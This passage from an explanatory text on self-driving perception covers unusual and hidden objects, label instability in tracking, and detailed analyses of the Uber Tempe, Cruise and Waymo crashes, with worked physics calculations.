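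Even common objects can be hard for models to recognize when they have an unusual form or little to do with the rest of the scene. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an image contained a given common object. GPT-4o answered 92% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 65% of the hardest set, which featured such objects. Google's Gemini fell from 91% to 64%, and guessing would score 50%. The researchers chose the hard questions partly because two other models had matched the image and label poorly, so a large drop was likely. Both tested models are also several generations old, so the size of the drop may not carry over to their successors.

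### Class imbalance and reliance on context

Training data contain far more of some objects than of others, and this class imbalance affects how a classifier labels ambiguous objects. Suppose a trailer is 10 times as likely as a lorry to appear as a certain boxy shape at a distance, but the training data contain 50 times as many lorries. A classifier that has learned both facts calculates odds of 50 to 10 in favour of a lorry and labels the shape "lorry" with 83% confidence. This is the best available guess and is right five times out of six, but it mislabels every trailer that looks this way.

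Ilyas and colleagues measured the detector's average precision, which summarizes precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100. It scored 58.3 for cars and 16.6 for trailers. Trailers were uncommon in the data, but that does not fully explain their low score, because motorcycles were also uncommon and scored 47.3, higher than pedestrians.

A network also learns from whatever surrounds an object, because the surroundings often predict the right answer. In simulator tests by Gerstenecker and colleagues, TransFuser++'s combined score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the main warning sign from a set of roadworks. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when they removed the cones but left the large construction warning in the lane, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object. It had learned to change lane for a pattern of cones rather than for a blocked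 road. It also swerved around a mailbox on the centre line that was not in its way, apparently because small objects in that position had been cones in training.

Driving models can also fail when familiar objects appear in unusual settings. SimLingo, a driving model built on a vision-language model, scored 98.5 in ordinary versions of one scene and 19.7 when a group of pedestrians walked along its lane. It collided in 87% of the pedestrian runs, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that was not there.

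Some changes did less damage. When the car only had to slow down or stop for an altered object ahead, scores fell by about 7% on average, and stickers or snow on stop signs did not affect three of the four models. A rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data lost less than 2% across all the unfamiliar routes, so the routes were not unreasonably hard.

### Why more driving does not use up the surprises

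Unusual objects and events form a long tail, meaning that each kind is rare but there are so many kinds that together they are common. Developers could collect examples of every unusual object if there were only a few hundred. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that the real world may contain so many rare surprises that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing cannot make a system safe.

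Suppose there are 100,000 kinds of unusual object, and a car meets each kind once per billion miles on average. It then meets an unusual object about every 10,000 miles. After a million miles, a fleet has met about 100 kinds, so the rate of first encounters has dropped by only 0.1%. After 100 million miles, it has met about 9,500 kinds and still meets a new one about every 11,000 miles.

In general, after n miles the expected rate of first encounters per mile is approximately

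r(n) = Σ pᵢe^(−pᵢn)

where pᵢ is the chance per mile of meeting kind i. A kind drops out of the sum once n is much larger than 1/pᵢ. A fixed set of equally rare kinds therefore does run out eventually, but a heavy tail has still rarer kinds behind them. The table compares two imaginary worlds. The first has 1,000 unusual kinds, each of which appears once per 10 million miles. The second adds 100,000 kinds that appear once per billion miles and 10 million kinds that appear once per 100 billion.

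| Miles already driven | Miles per first encounter, one level of rarity | Miles per first encounter, three levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 11,000 | 3,400 |
| 100 million | 220 million | 5,300 |
| 10 billion | practically never | 11,000 |

In the second world, 10,000 times as much driving makes first encounters only about three times rarer. Even this overstates the benefit, because the calculation assumes that one example is enough to learn from.

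Nobody knows every kind of unusual object on the road, but a fleet can use its records to estimate the chance that the next unusual object it meets will be of a new kind. The Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If a fleet logs 500 unusual objects and 200 of them are the only one of their kind, the estimate is 40%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) shows that no method can estimate this chance reliably for every distribution, but that Good–Turing works well for heavy-tailed ones. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea to kinds that a system has met too rarely to handle reliably.

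A vehicle's first encounter with a strange object does not always lead to a crash, since many such objects lie harmlessly beside the road. But even a very large dataset can miss the worst cases. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares them to a lottery's grand prize, which a sample of tickets is unlikely to include.

### Do vision-language models remove the problem?

A vision-language model learns from huge collections of images and text, mostly from the internet, so its training data probably include wardrobes even if no test car has recorded one. Many developers now build driving models on top of vision-language models, hoping these will recognise objects that are missing from road data.

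There is good evidence that this broader training helps with detection. Ilyas and colleagues tested Grounding DINO, which searches an image for the objects named in a text prompt. Without training on road obstacles, it reached an average precision of 48.3 on RoadObstacle, compared with 11.3 for the detector with seven labels. On LostAndFound, the scores were 26.4 and 5.4.

Prompting still relies on a list of phrases, however, and nobody can name an unknown object in advance. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, to check suspicious patches of road. CLIP compares a patch with each phrase on a list and applies softmax to the results, so its probabilities also compare only the phrases on the list. The list can include vague phrases such as "something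 unusual in a driving scene", which at least give an unknown object a label it could match.

Adapting a general model to driving can also weaken the broad recognition ability that made it attractive. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, collected 1,000 rare road scenes and asked models to list the important objects. InternVL3-8B, a general model, had a recall of 55.2%. ReCogDrive-8B, a driving model made from it, had a recall of 41.3% and missed things such as rocks and kerbs that the original had identified, although it answered questions about traffic slightly better. Another language model scored the lists, but the ranking hardly changed when Mao and colleagues used different ones.

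*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven planners on 3,181 pairs of images, each made up of a real street scene and a copy edited to include a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface. Depending on the planner, the planned path entered the danger area in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. The four planners that use vision-language models did so in 79% to 83% of cases, no better than ST-P3, a 2022 planner without one, which did so in 78%. The test looks at a single plan, so a car that would have corrected itself a moment later still fails. It also does not show whether the planners failed to detect the hazard or detected it and still planned a path through it.

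Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, came closer to separating the two. They inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into more than 4,000 real scenes, directly in the car's path and between half a second and two seconds ahead, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. These objects are familiar, but ordinary driving data rarely show them in this position. A standard detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images, yet six driving models reacted weakly or not at all. Even with the best combination of model, object and distance, 62% of the plans were unsafe.

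Two of the six, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, write a short line of reasoning before they plan. When a pedestrian was in the way, the text usually mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing or stopping, but the planned path did not slow the car enough, so the models were ignoring a detection they had made. The text described stationary cars as stationary in only a third of cases for one model and a quarter for the other, so with these cars recognition had failed as well as braking. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports the same gap between recognition and braking in Alpamayo 1.5. Without retraining, adding an explicit constraint while the model generated its path cut the share of plans that ran into the obstacle from 58.1% to 14.5%.

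Class imbalance may explain part of this, because ordinary driving contains very little emergency braking. Over successive training stages, the smaller ReCogDrive-2B's score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8, while the benefit it gained from seeing a stationary car in its path fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3. However, the first stage also used a different planning component.

Theodoridis and colleagues then trained only the planning component of ReCogDrive-2B on edited scenes, leaving its vision-language model unchanged. After this training, seeing the hazard raised the share of safe plans by 41 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before it. The gain was 28 points with animals, which the extra training had not included. They conclude that a model can learn to brake hard without training on every object that might require it, because the endless variety of unusual situations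 calls for only a few responses.

This result can be consistent with the finding that ReCogDrive forgets rare objects, because the two experiments tested different abilities. Mao and colleagues asked the larger version to name objects, while the braking test only required the smaller version to detect that something blocked the road. A car can stop for a wardrobe without identifying it. It needs more information about the object when stopping is itself dangerous. On a motorway, for example, it needs to distinguish an empty cardboard box from a concrete block.

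## When an object is detected but its label keeps changing

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, from about 107 m away. The software then labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of how she had been moving.

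The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right of two through lanes. The woman was walking from the central reservation, on the car's left, towards the right-hand kerb. The road was dry and had working street lights, but no crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Path the software predicted for her |
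|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, changing several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
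| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, every path the software predicted for the pedestrian stayed out of the car's lane, so the planner did not respond to her. The car was slowing slightly, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her on the right, which would have worked if she had been standing still. But she was walking to the right, so by 1.2 seconds before the impact the plan was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency for the first time.

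### How the label set the predicted path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and the goal that came with its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle or bicycle. When the label changed, the software treated the object as new and no longer used the positions recorded before the change.

Without a history of her positions, the software could not tell how fast she was crossing. A single lidar reading gives a position but no speed, and radar's Doppler measurement barely registers sideways movement. If each lidar position can be wrong by 0.3 m, two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart can give a speed that is wrong by 6 m/s, faster than most people run. When the readings are 1.7 seconds apart, the same errors change the speed by at most 0.35 m/s.

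The label changes therefore explain why the software repeatedly predicted that she would stand still, but not why it sometimes predicted that she would travel along the left lane. It made the left-lane predictions when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, because it then also applied the goal of a vehicle or bicycle in that lane. The software switched between these two predictions, and both were wrong because she was crossing the road.

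The correct label would not have solved this immediately. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk because its design did not account for people crossing elsewhere. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only if it kept detecting the person as a pedestrian.

People crossing between junctions were a known hazard. Uber trained its operators to expect them, and its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

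### Predicting her path from positions alone

The positions in the NTSB report are enough to estimate where she was going without deciding what she was. When the radar first detected her, she was about 3 m from the kerb of the central reservation. By 3.9 seconds before the impact, she had just entered the left through lane, about 6 m from that kerb. Her sideways speed was therefore

(6 m − 3 m) / 1.7 s ≈ 1.8 m/s

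Each through lane was 4.1 m wide. At that speed she would enter the car's lane after about 2.3 seconds and leave it after about 4.6. The car was 74 m away and moving at 20 m/s, so it would arrive in 3.7 seconds, while she was still in its lane.

The estimate can be rough, because any speed between about 1.1 and 2.2 m/s would have put her in the lane when the car arrived. It also matches the car's data, which show her partly in its lane 1.5 seconds before the impact, almost exactly when she would have entered it according to the calculation.

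With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², the car needed about 39 m to stop, a little over half the distance available. Even firm but not violent braking, at 3 m/s², would have been almost enough to stop it before it reached her.

A system that assumed every object would keep moving in a straight line would constantly brake unnecessarily, because many people walk towards a road and then stop at the kerb. This is a weaker objection to making that assumption about someone who is already in the road and has crossed the turning lanes at a steady pace.

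### One second without braking

When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the pedestrian. To stop in time, it had to decelerate at more than 8 m/s². Police tests found that the car could average about 9 m/s² on that road, but Uber had limited automated braking to 7 m/s². The software therefore began "action suppression", a one-second delay meant to guard against false alarms.

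Uber relied on the operator to take over during this one-second pause, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about one second before the impact. When the pause ended, the car was less than 4 m from the woman. Hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, so the software only sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

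The pause used up nearly all the remaining time, but removing it alone would have helped only modestly. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration changes, to 5 m/s³, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s². If it had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. With the 20 m/s³ limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes.

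The car's original Volvo automatic emergency braking system could detect pedestrians and might have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 versions the car avoided her, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

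The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor. It calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

### What Uber changed

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions even if the label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

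Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian from 88 m away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, early enough to prevent the crash. This result does not show how much the preserved history contributed, because the new software also got the label right.

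Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the pause. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how the change would work at 45 mph.

### Labels in newer tracking software

Developers still use labels to predict movement. A common tracking method, the Kalman filter, predicts an object's next position and combines this with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. *CANMOT* (2026) shows that different kinds of road user move differently, and that uncertainty along an object's direction of travel differs from uncertainty across it. A filter set up for cars can therefore follow cars more accurately, but it may treat the sideways steps of a pedestrian mislabelled as a car as measurement errors.

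Prediction software can reduce the errors caused by a changing label by considering several possible labels at once. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty*, point out that such software typically uses only the most likely label, even when the perception system has calculated a probability for each. It then treats an object that is 51% likely to be a cyclist and 49% likely to be a pedestrian as if it were certainly a cyclist. Their model used all the probabilities and predicted paths significantly better when the label was uncertain.

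Autoware, an open-source driving system, does something similar for certain labels. According to its documentation, the *multi_object_tracker* runs pedestrian and bicycle models at the same time so that a track can survive a change between the two labels. But by default, the tracker sorts objects into three groups, one for vehicles, one for people and two-wheelers, and one for unknown objects. A new detection can join an existing track only if both are in the same group. An object whose label changed from vehicle to unknown to bicycle, as in Tempe, would therefore not match its old track at either change. The software also estimates the speed of unknown objects but, by default, does not pass their motion on to later modules.

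A stable label would help. *map_based_prediction*, which documents Autoware's prediction module, describes a straight-line path for people away from crosswalks, so a pedestrian without a crossing goal would not be treated as "stationary" for that reason alone.

Tracks can also break when the label is correct, especially in crowds. According to *HiMAP* (2026), nearly all methods for predicting movement assume reliable tracking, although most trackers score below 72% on a standard measure of how consistently they keep each object's identity. *HiMAP* instead reconstructs an object's past path from detections without identities, so a broken track need not erase that path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) describes intermittent labelling and tracking in a later crash, during the last two seconds before a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian.

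### An articulated bus and a towed pickup

Software can keep track of an object and still predict its movement wrongly, as two recalls of driverless cars show. On 23 March 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the car had detected both halves of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop. The rear half then hid the front half from the sensors, and the bus slowed down. The software calculated that the hidden front half was still moving forward and the rear half would follow it, so the car braked too late.

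Claims Journal (2023) reported that the collision caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries. Cruise traced the fault to software it had released in January. It updated its cars two days after the crash and recalled the earlier software on 300 vehicles.

On 11 December 2023, in Phoenix, a Waymo robotaxi hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck was driving in the central turning lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane to its right, where the robotaxi was approaching from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was hurt.

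Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles but does not say what path the software predicted. One possibility is that it predicted the pickup would move in the direction its body pointed, as vehicles on their own wheels normally do, although the towed pickup was keeping its position in the lane. If a vehicle is angled at 20 degrees to the road and travels at 10 m/s, its predicted sideways speed would be 3.4 m/s, enough to cross most of a lane in one second.

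Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) covers 444 vehicles and describes the situation as exceptionally rare. But once it had occurred, it was likely to happen again, because cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake. Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and finished on 12 January.

In all three cases, the software detected the object but predicted its movement using a rule that is usually right. Bicycles in a lane generally follow the lane, and the back of a bus follows the front. The object's movement differed from the prediction, but the software did not correct the prediction in time. Neither recall report mentions a changing label, so a better classifier might not have prevented those collisions.

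The evidence for the two recalls is also less detailed. The NTSB published a timeline of the Tempe crash in steps as short as a tenth of a second, whereas Cruise and Waymo wrote their own brief accounts and left the form's "cause" field unanswered. The consequences in the recall cases were much milder than in Tempe, but those vehicles had no operator on board to intervene if the software failed.

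The remedies differ too. Uber's software needed to keep old measurements instead of discarding them. Cruise's software relied too heavily on what it had inferred about the hidden half of the bus, and needed to give more weight to the slowing rear half directly in front of the car.

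## Partly hidden objects and objects that emerge from behind others

When Cruise's robotaxi hit the articulated bus, its sensors could detect only the bus's rear half, so the software had to estimate what the front half was doing. Perception systems make estimates like this constantly, because many objects on a busy street are partly hidden behind others. If an object is completely hidden, the software can only allow for the chance that it is there.

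### What a sensor loses when part of an object is hidden

The most familiar cause of hidden objects is occlusion, where one object hides part or all of another, as when a parked car covers a child's legs. An object can also extend beyond the edge of the image, which researchers call truncation. For example, a lorry passing close by may fill the front camera's view with a single wheel and plain panel. Objects can hide parts of themselves too. A crouching person's legs fold in front of the body, and a bicycle directly ahead looks like a narrow upright shape. No other object blocks the view in these cases, so software can't attribute the missing parts to an obstacle.

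When an object is partly hidden, the detector can lose the distinctive parts it relies on to recognise it, such as wheels, legs or a head. The box around the object also becomes too small. If a car covers the lower 0.8 m of a person 1.7 m tall, a box around the visible part has an IoU of only 0.53 with the true box, just above the 0.5 that many tests require for a correct detection. If the person is behind another pedestrian instead, the software may also delete the hidden person's box as a duplicate.

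Losing the point where an object touches the ground can cause a much larger error. On a flat road, a camera system can estimate distance from how far an object's base appears below the horizon:

Z = fh / y

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, h its height above the road and y the number of pixels between the horizon and the base. With f = 1,000 and h = 1.5 m, the feet of a person 15 m away are 100 pixels below the horizon. If a parked car hides the lower 0.8 m of the person, the lowest visible point is only 47 pixels below the horizon. Software that mistakes this point for the feet calculates a distance of 32 m, more than twice the true one.

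Lidar measures distance directly, but it needs enough points to form a recognisable shape. A lidar whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.3 degrees apart vertically returns about 115 points from an adult 20 m away and about 29 from an adult 40 m away. If three quarters of the person at 40 m is hidden, it returns only about 7 points, which could equally come from a post or a bush.

### How datasets grade visibility

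Developers need to know how quickly detection gets worse as more of an object disappears, so the people who label test images also record how much of each object is visible. KITTI, a widely used German dataset, grades objects as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown, and separately records the share that lies outside the image. The dataset nuScenes uses four bands: up to 40% visible, 40% to 60%, 60% to 80%, and more than 80%. In CityPersons, which covers pedestrians, annotators draw one box around the whole body, including their estimate of the hidden part, and another around the visible part. The hidden share is then

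1 − (visible area / full area)

On the CityPersons dataset, CSP, a pedestrian detector published in 2019, missed 7.3% of people who were at most 10% hidden, 10.4% of those who were 10% to 35% hidden, and 49.3% of those who were more than 35% hidden. These figures are averages over a range of thresholds, from one false alarm per hundred images to one per image. Newer detectors miss fewer people in every group, but heavily hidden people are still the hardest to find. Hiding only a person's shins hardly affects detection, but the detector has little left to recognise once the torso is hidden too.

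The KITTI and nuScenes benchmarks reveal little about the most dangerous cases. KITTI's hardest standard category leaves out objects that are more than half outside the image, and nuScenes does not score objects that returned no lidar or radar points. This is fair to the detector, which cannot find something that no sensor could measure, but it means that a child completely behind a van has no effect on the score. A car whose detector scores very well may still drive past the van too fast.

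### Recognising parts and estimating the rest

A detector can find a partly hidden person by recognising parts separately. Suppose it scores the head, torso and legs and takes the average. A fully visible person might score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, for an average of 0.8. If only the head is visible, the scores might be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the average of 0.37 falls below a detection threshold of 0.5. Software that finds a parked car where the torso and legs should be can leave out those two scores and keep the 0.9. Many newer networks have no explicit list of parts. Their developers instead cover random patches of the training images so that the network learns not to depend on any one feature.

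A detector that identifies a pedestrian from the head alone is more likely to mistake a headrest, a balloon or a face on a poster for a person, and the car may brake for it.

Once the software has detected the visible part of an object, it must then estimate how far the whole object extends. Researchers call this amodal detection. Annotators draw boxes around whole objects, including the hidden parts, and the network learns to predict these boxes from the visible part, the object's label and the surroundings. If only the front of a car sticks out from behind a lorry, the network will probably predict a box of normal car length, about 4.5 m.

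The guessed length of a partly hidden car will be too short if the car is towing a trailer, and a planner routing the vehicle behind the car would then steer it into the trailer. If the guess is too long, the planner treats clear road as blocked and stops unnecessarily. A safer design gives the planner a range of possible lengths instead of a single box, and narrows that range as more of the object comes into view.

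### Keeping a track alive through a gap

If an object disappears for a moment, tracking software can predict where it has gone. Suppose a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s passes behind a van 5 m long. The person is out of view for 3.3 seconds. During that time the software moves its estimate forward at 1.5 m/s and also enlarges the area in which the person could be, because people speed up, slow down and turn. If the person can accelerate by 1 m/s², the position could be wrong by

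½at² = 0.5 m after one second, 2 m after two and 4.5 m after three.

After three seconds, the person could therefore be almost anywhere behind the van or already coming out at either end.

Trackers normally delete an object after a set number of missed detections. If that limit amounts to one second, the software drops this pedestrian while the van is still in the way. When the person reappears, the software starts a new track with no speed history, much as Uber's software did in Tempe each time the object's label changed. A longer limit can cause other errors. The car may slow for a person who has already gone into a shop. If someone else comes out from behind the van, the software may give the new person the old one's speed and direction.

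A better rule considers why the detection was missed. If a van blocks the sensors' view of the predicted position, failing to detect the person is not evidence that they have left. If the sensors have a clear view of the position and detect nobody there, the software can delete the track much sooner.

### Treating unseen space as possibly occupied

None of these methods helps with a person the sensors have never detected. The software has to work out which areas are hidden and plan as if someone could emerge from them. It traces lines from the sensors to the nearest surfaces and marks everything behind those surfaces as unknown. It then assumes that a pedestrian or vehicle is at the edge of the unknown area, moving at a plausible speed, and picks a speed at which the car could still respond.

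The sight line therefore limits the speed. If a person could first become visible at a distance d, the highest speed from which the car can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

where t is the delay before braking and a the deceleration. With 5 m of warning, a delay of 0.2 s and braking at 7 m/s², this is 7.1 m/s, or about 16 mph.

A car travelling slightly faster, at 7.6 m/s (17 mph), covers 1.5 m during the delay and has 3.5 m left for braking. Its speed at impact is

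√(7.6² − 2 × 7 × 3.48) ≈ 3 m/s

or nearly 7 mph. The same calculation for other speeds shows how much the approach matters.

| Approach speed | Speed after 5 m |
|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops after 2.3 m |
| 15 mph | Stops after 4.6 m |
| 17 mph | 7 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph |

Slowing from 17 to 15 mph removes the impact entirely, while speeding up from 17 to 20 mph almost doubles the impact speed.

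If the hidden space turns out to be empty, slowing down has only delayed the car. Driving 100 m at 16 mph instead of 25 mph takes about five seconds longer. But a car that applied the rule to every gap between parked cars would often have to crawl. A child who runs at 3 m/s from a gap 1 m to the side of the car's path reaches that path in a third of a second, and the car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at about 2 mph or less. Designers therefore have to judge how likely someone is to come out, using clues such as a nearby school, the time of day and other children on the pavement. If they underestimate this, the car will be going too fast to stop in time, however good its detector is.

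### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published on 3 March. The day was clear and the road was dry. The car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school, turned left onto 24th Street and was heading north, empty, at 17 mph.

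Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the lane opposite a Waymo. A girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, went round its front and crossed quickly behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a tall SUV stopped ahead of it. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from the Waymo's left and had almost cleared its path, so it might have missed her if it had arrived a fraction of a second later. She fell, then walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

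NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation five days after the crash, describes the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB, which had video from the school and the car, says it was in the drop-off queue. Either way, the SUV hid the girl, and a line of stopped cars outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly strong clue that children may get out.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also says that, in its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Neither agency has confirmed the impact speed or the comparison.

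If these figures are right, the faster response mattered, because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. Assuming both braked at 7 m/s², the modelled driver would have started braking only about 0.3 seconds later than the Waymo. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 m at that rate and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 m, and a car at 17 mph covers the 2.3 m difference in 0.3 seconds.

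The comparison also assumes that the human approached at the same speed as the Waymo. If the Waymo needed 0.2 s to start braking and the human 0.5 s, a human who had slowed to about 13.5 mph because of the school and the queue would also have hit the girl at about 6 mph, and a still slower one might not have hit her at all. But many drivers would have gone faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco initiative on autonomous vehicles, said that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many humans in school zones, and that a faster collision would have been much more severe.

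NHTSA is investigating how the car approached the crash site as well as how it braked. It asked whether the car drove with appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, with children nearby, and how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, including whether they obey posted speed limits. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 m earlier. At a steady 17 mph, the car would have left that zone about 1.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone.

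In a later request, NHTSA asked how Waymo maps school zones and sets speeds for them, how often its cars have driven through one, and how the cars detect and classify children and groups of children. The answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentions the investigation but no outcome. The NTSB has not announced a probable cause either.

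### A person under the car

A car's sensors can also lose track of a person because the car itself blocks their view. This happened in San Francisco on the night of 2 October 2023, when a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran over a woman, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find out why, and filed the analysis with California regulators with confidential information redacted (Cruise, 2024).

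The woman was crossing against the signal. The robotaxi's software had tracked her for more than half a minute and labelled her correctly when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her at about 22 mph. The software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, but not whether they would hit each other. It stopped tracking her consistently about a second after the Nissan struck her. The Nissan carried her forward and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

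The woman landed in the robotaxi's path 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was 6.6 m from the point of impact. It started braking only 0.25 seconds before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would just have avoided her. A system that waited until she was in the lane would therefore have needed to react instantly. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, in which the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the deadline for braking. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* argues that a pedestrian stuck in traffic and then hit in the next lane should have been enough warning. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her too is better supported, because people typically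 take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

The dragging after the impact was easier to avoid than the impact itself. The robotaxi stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting the woman, then began to move again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise's software selected the car's response to a collision based partly on where the car had been hit. In this case, the car should have stopped and stayed where it was. But the software's estimate of the woman's position was wrong, so it classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over to the edge of the road. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error caused the software to reject that position.

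When it responded to a collision, the software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the unstable label as a cause of the second movement. The software needed a more accurate position for the pedestrian, which is difficult to get so close to the car. Suppose a lidar is 2 m above the road and 2 m behind the front bumper, and the edge of the bonnet is 0.9 m high. The bonnet then hides the road for the first 1.6 m ahead of the bumper, and a person lying down, about 0.3 m high, is completely hidden within about 1.1 m of the bumper. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* names this kind of blind area as one reason for the wrong diagnosis.

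The woman's feet and lower legs stayed in view of a wide-angle camera on the vehicle's left side from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them. This was an unusual view, with most of her body hidden and her legs next to a wheel, but even an unclassified object there could have been a reason not to move.

The woman's body resisted the car's movement, which made the left rear wheel turn by a different amount from the others. The software treated this mismatch as a fault and eventually stopped the car, without detecting that anyone was underneath.

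The tracking rule for a pedestrian behind a van would also have helped here. If a person disappears right next to the bumper and the sensors have no clear view of the ground there, the software should assume that the person is still there. If that assumption is wrong, the stationary car blocks a lane until somebody checks. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) proposes that a car that has hit a pedestrian should wait for a remote worker's confirmation before it moves. In this crash, the car was already pulling over when Cruise's remote staff connected to it.

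Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so on that estimate the chance of at least one such collision by then was about 5% to 40%. Cruise said that with the updated software the car would have stayed where it was.

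The recall covered only the car's behaviour after a collision, although NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, including five collisions, three of which caused injuries. The agency closed the case in January 2025 without ruling on whether the cars were careful enough, because Cruise had filed the recall and no longer had any cars on public roads.

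## Why animals on the road are hard to detect and to respond to

An animal, like a pedestrian, can run out from behind a parked car or disappear under the front bumper. The perception system may have no label for its species. Many animals also cross unlit roads at night. Even if a car detects an animal early enough to stop, braking hard can cause a crash with the vehicle behind.

### Size, pose, darkness and movement

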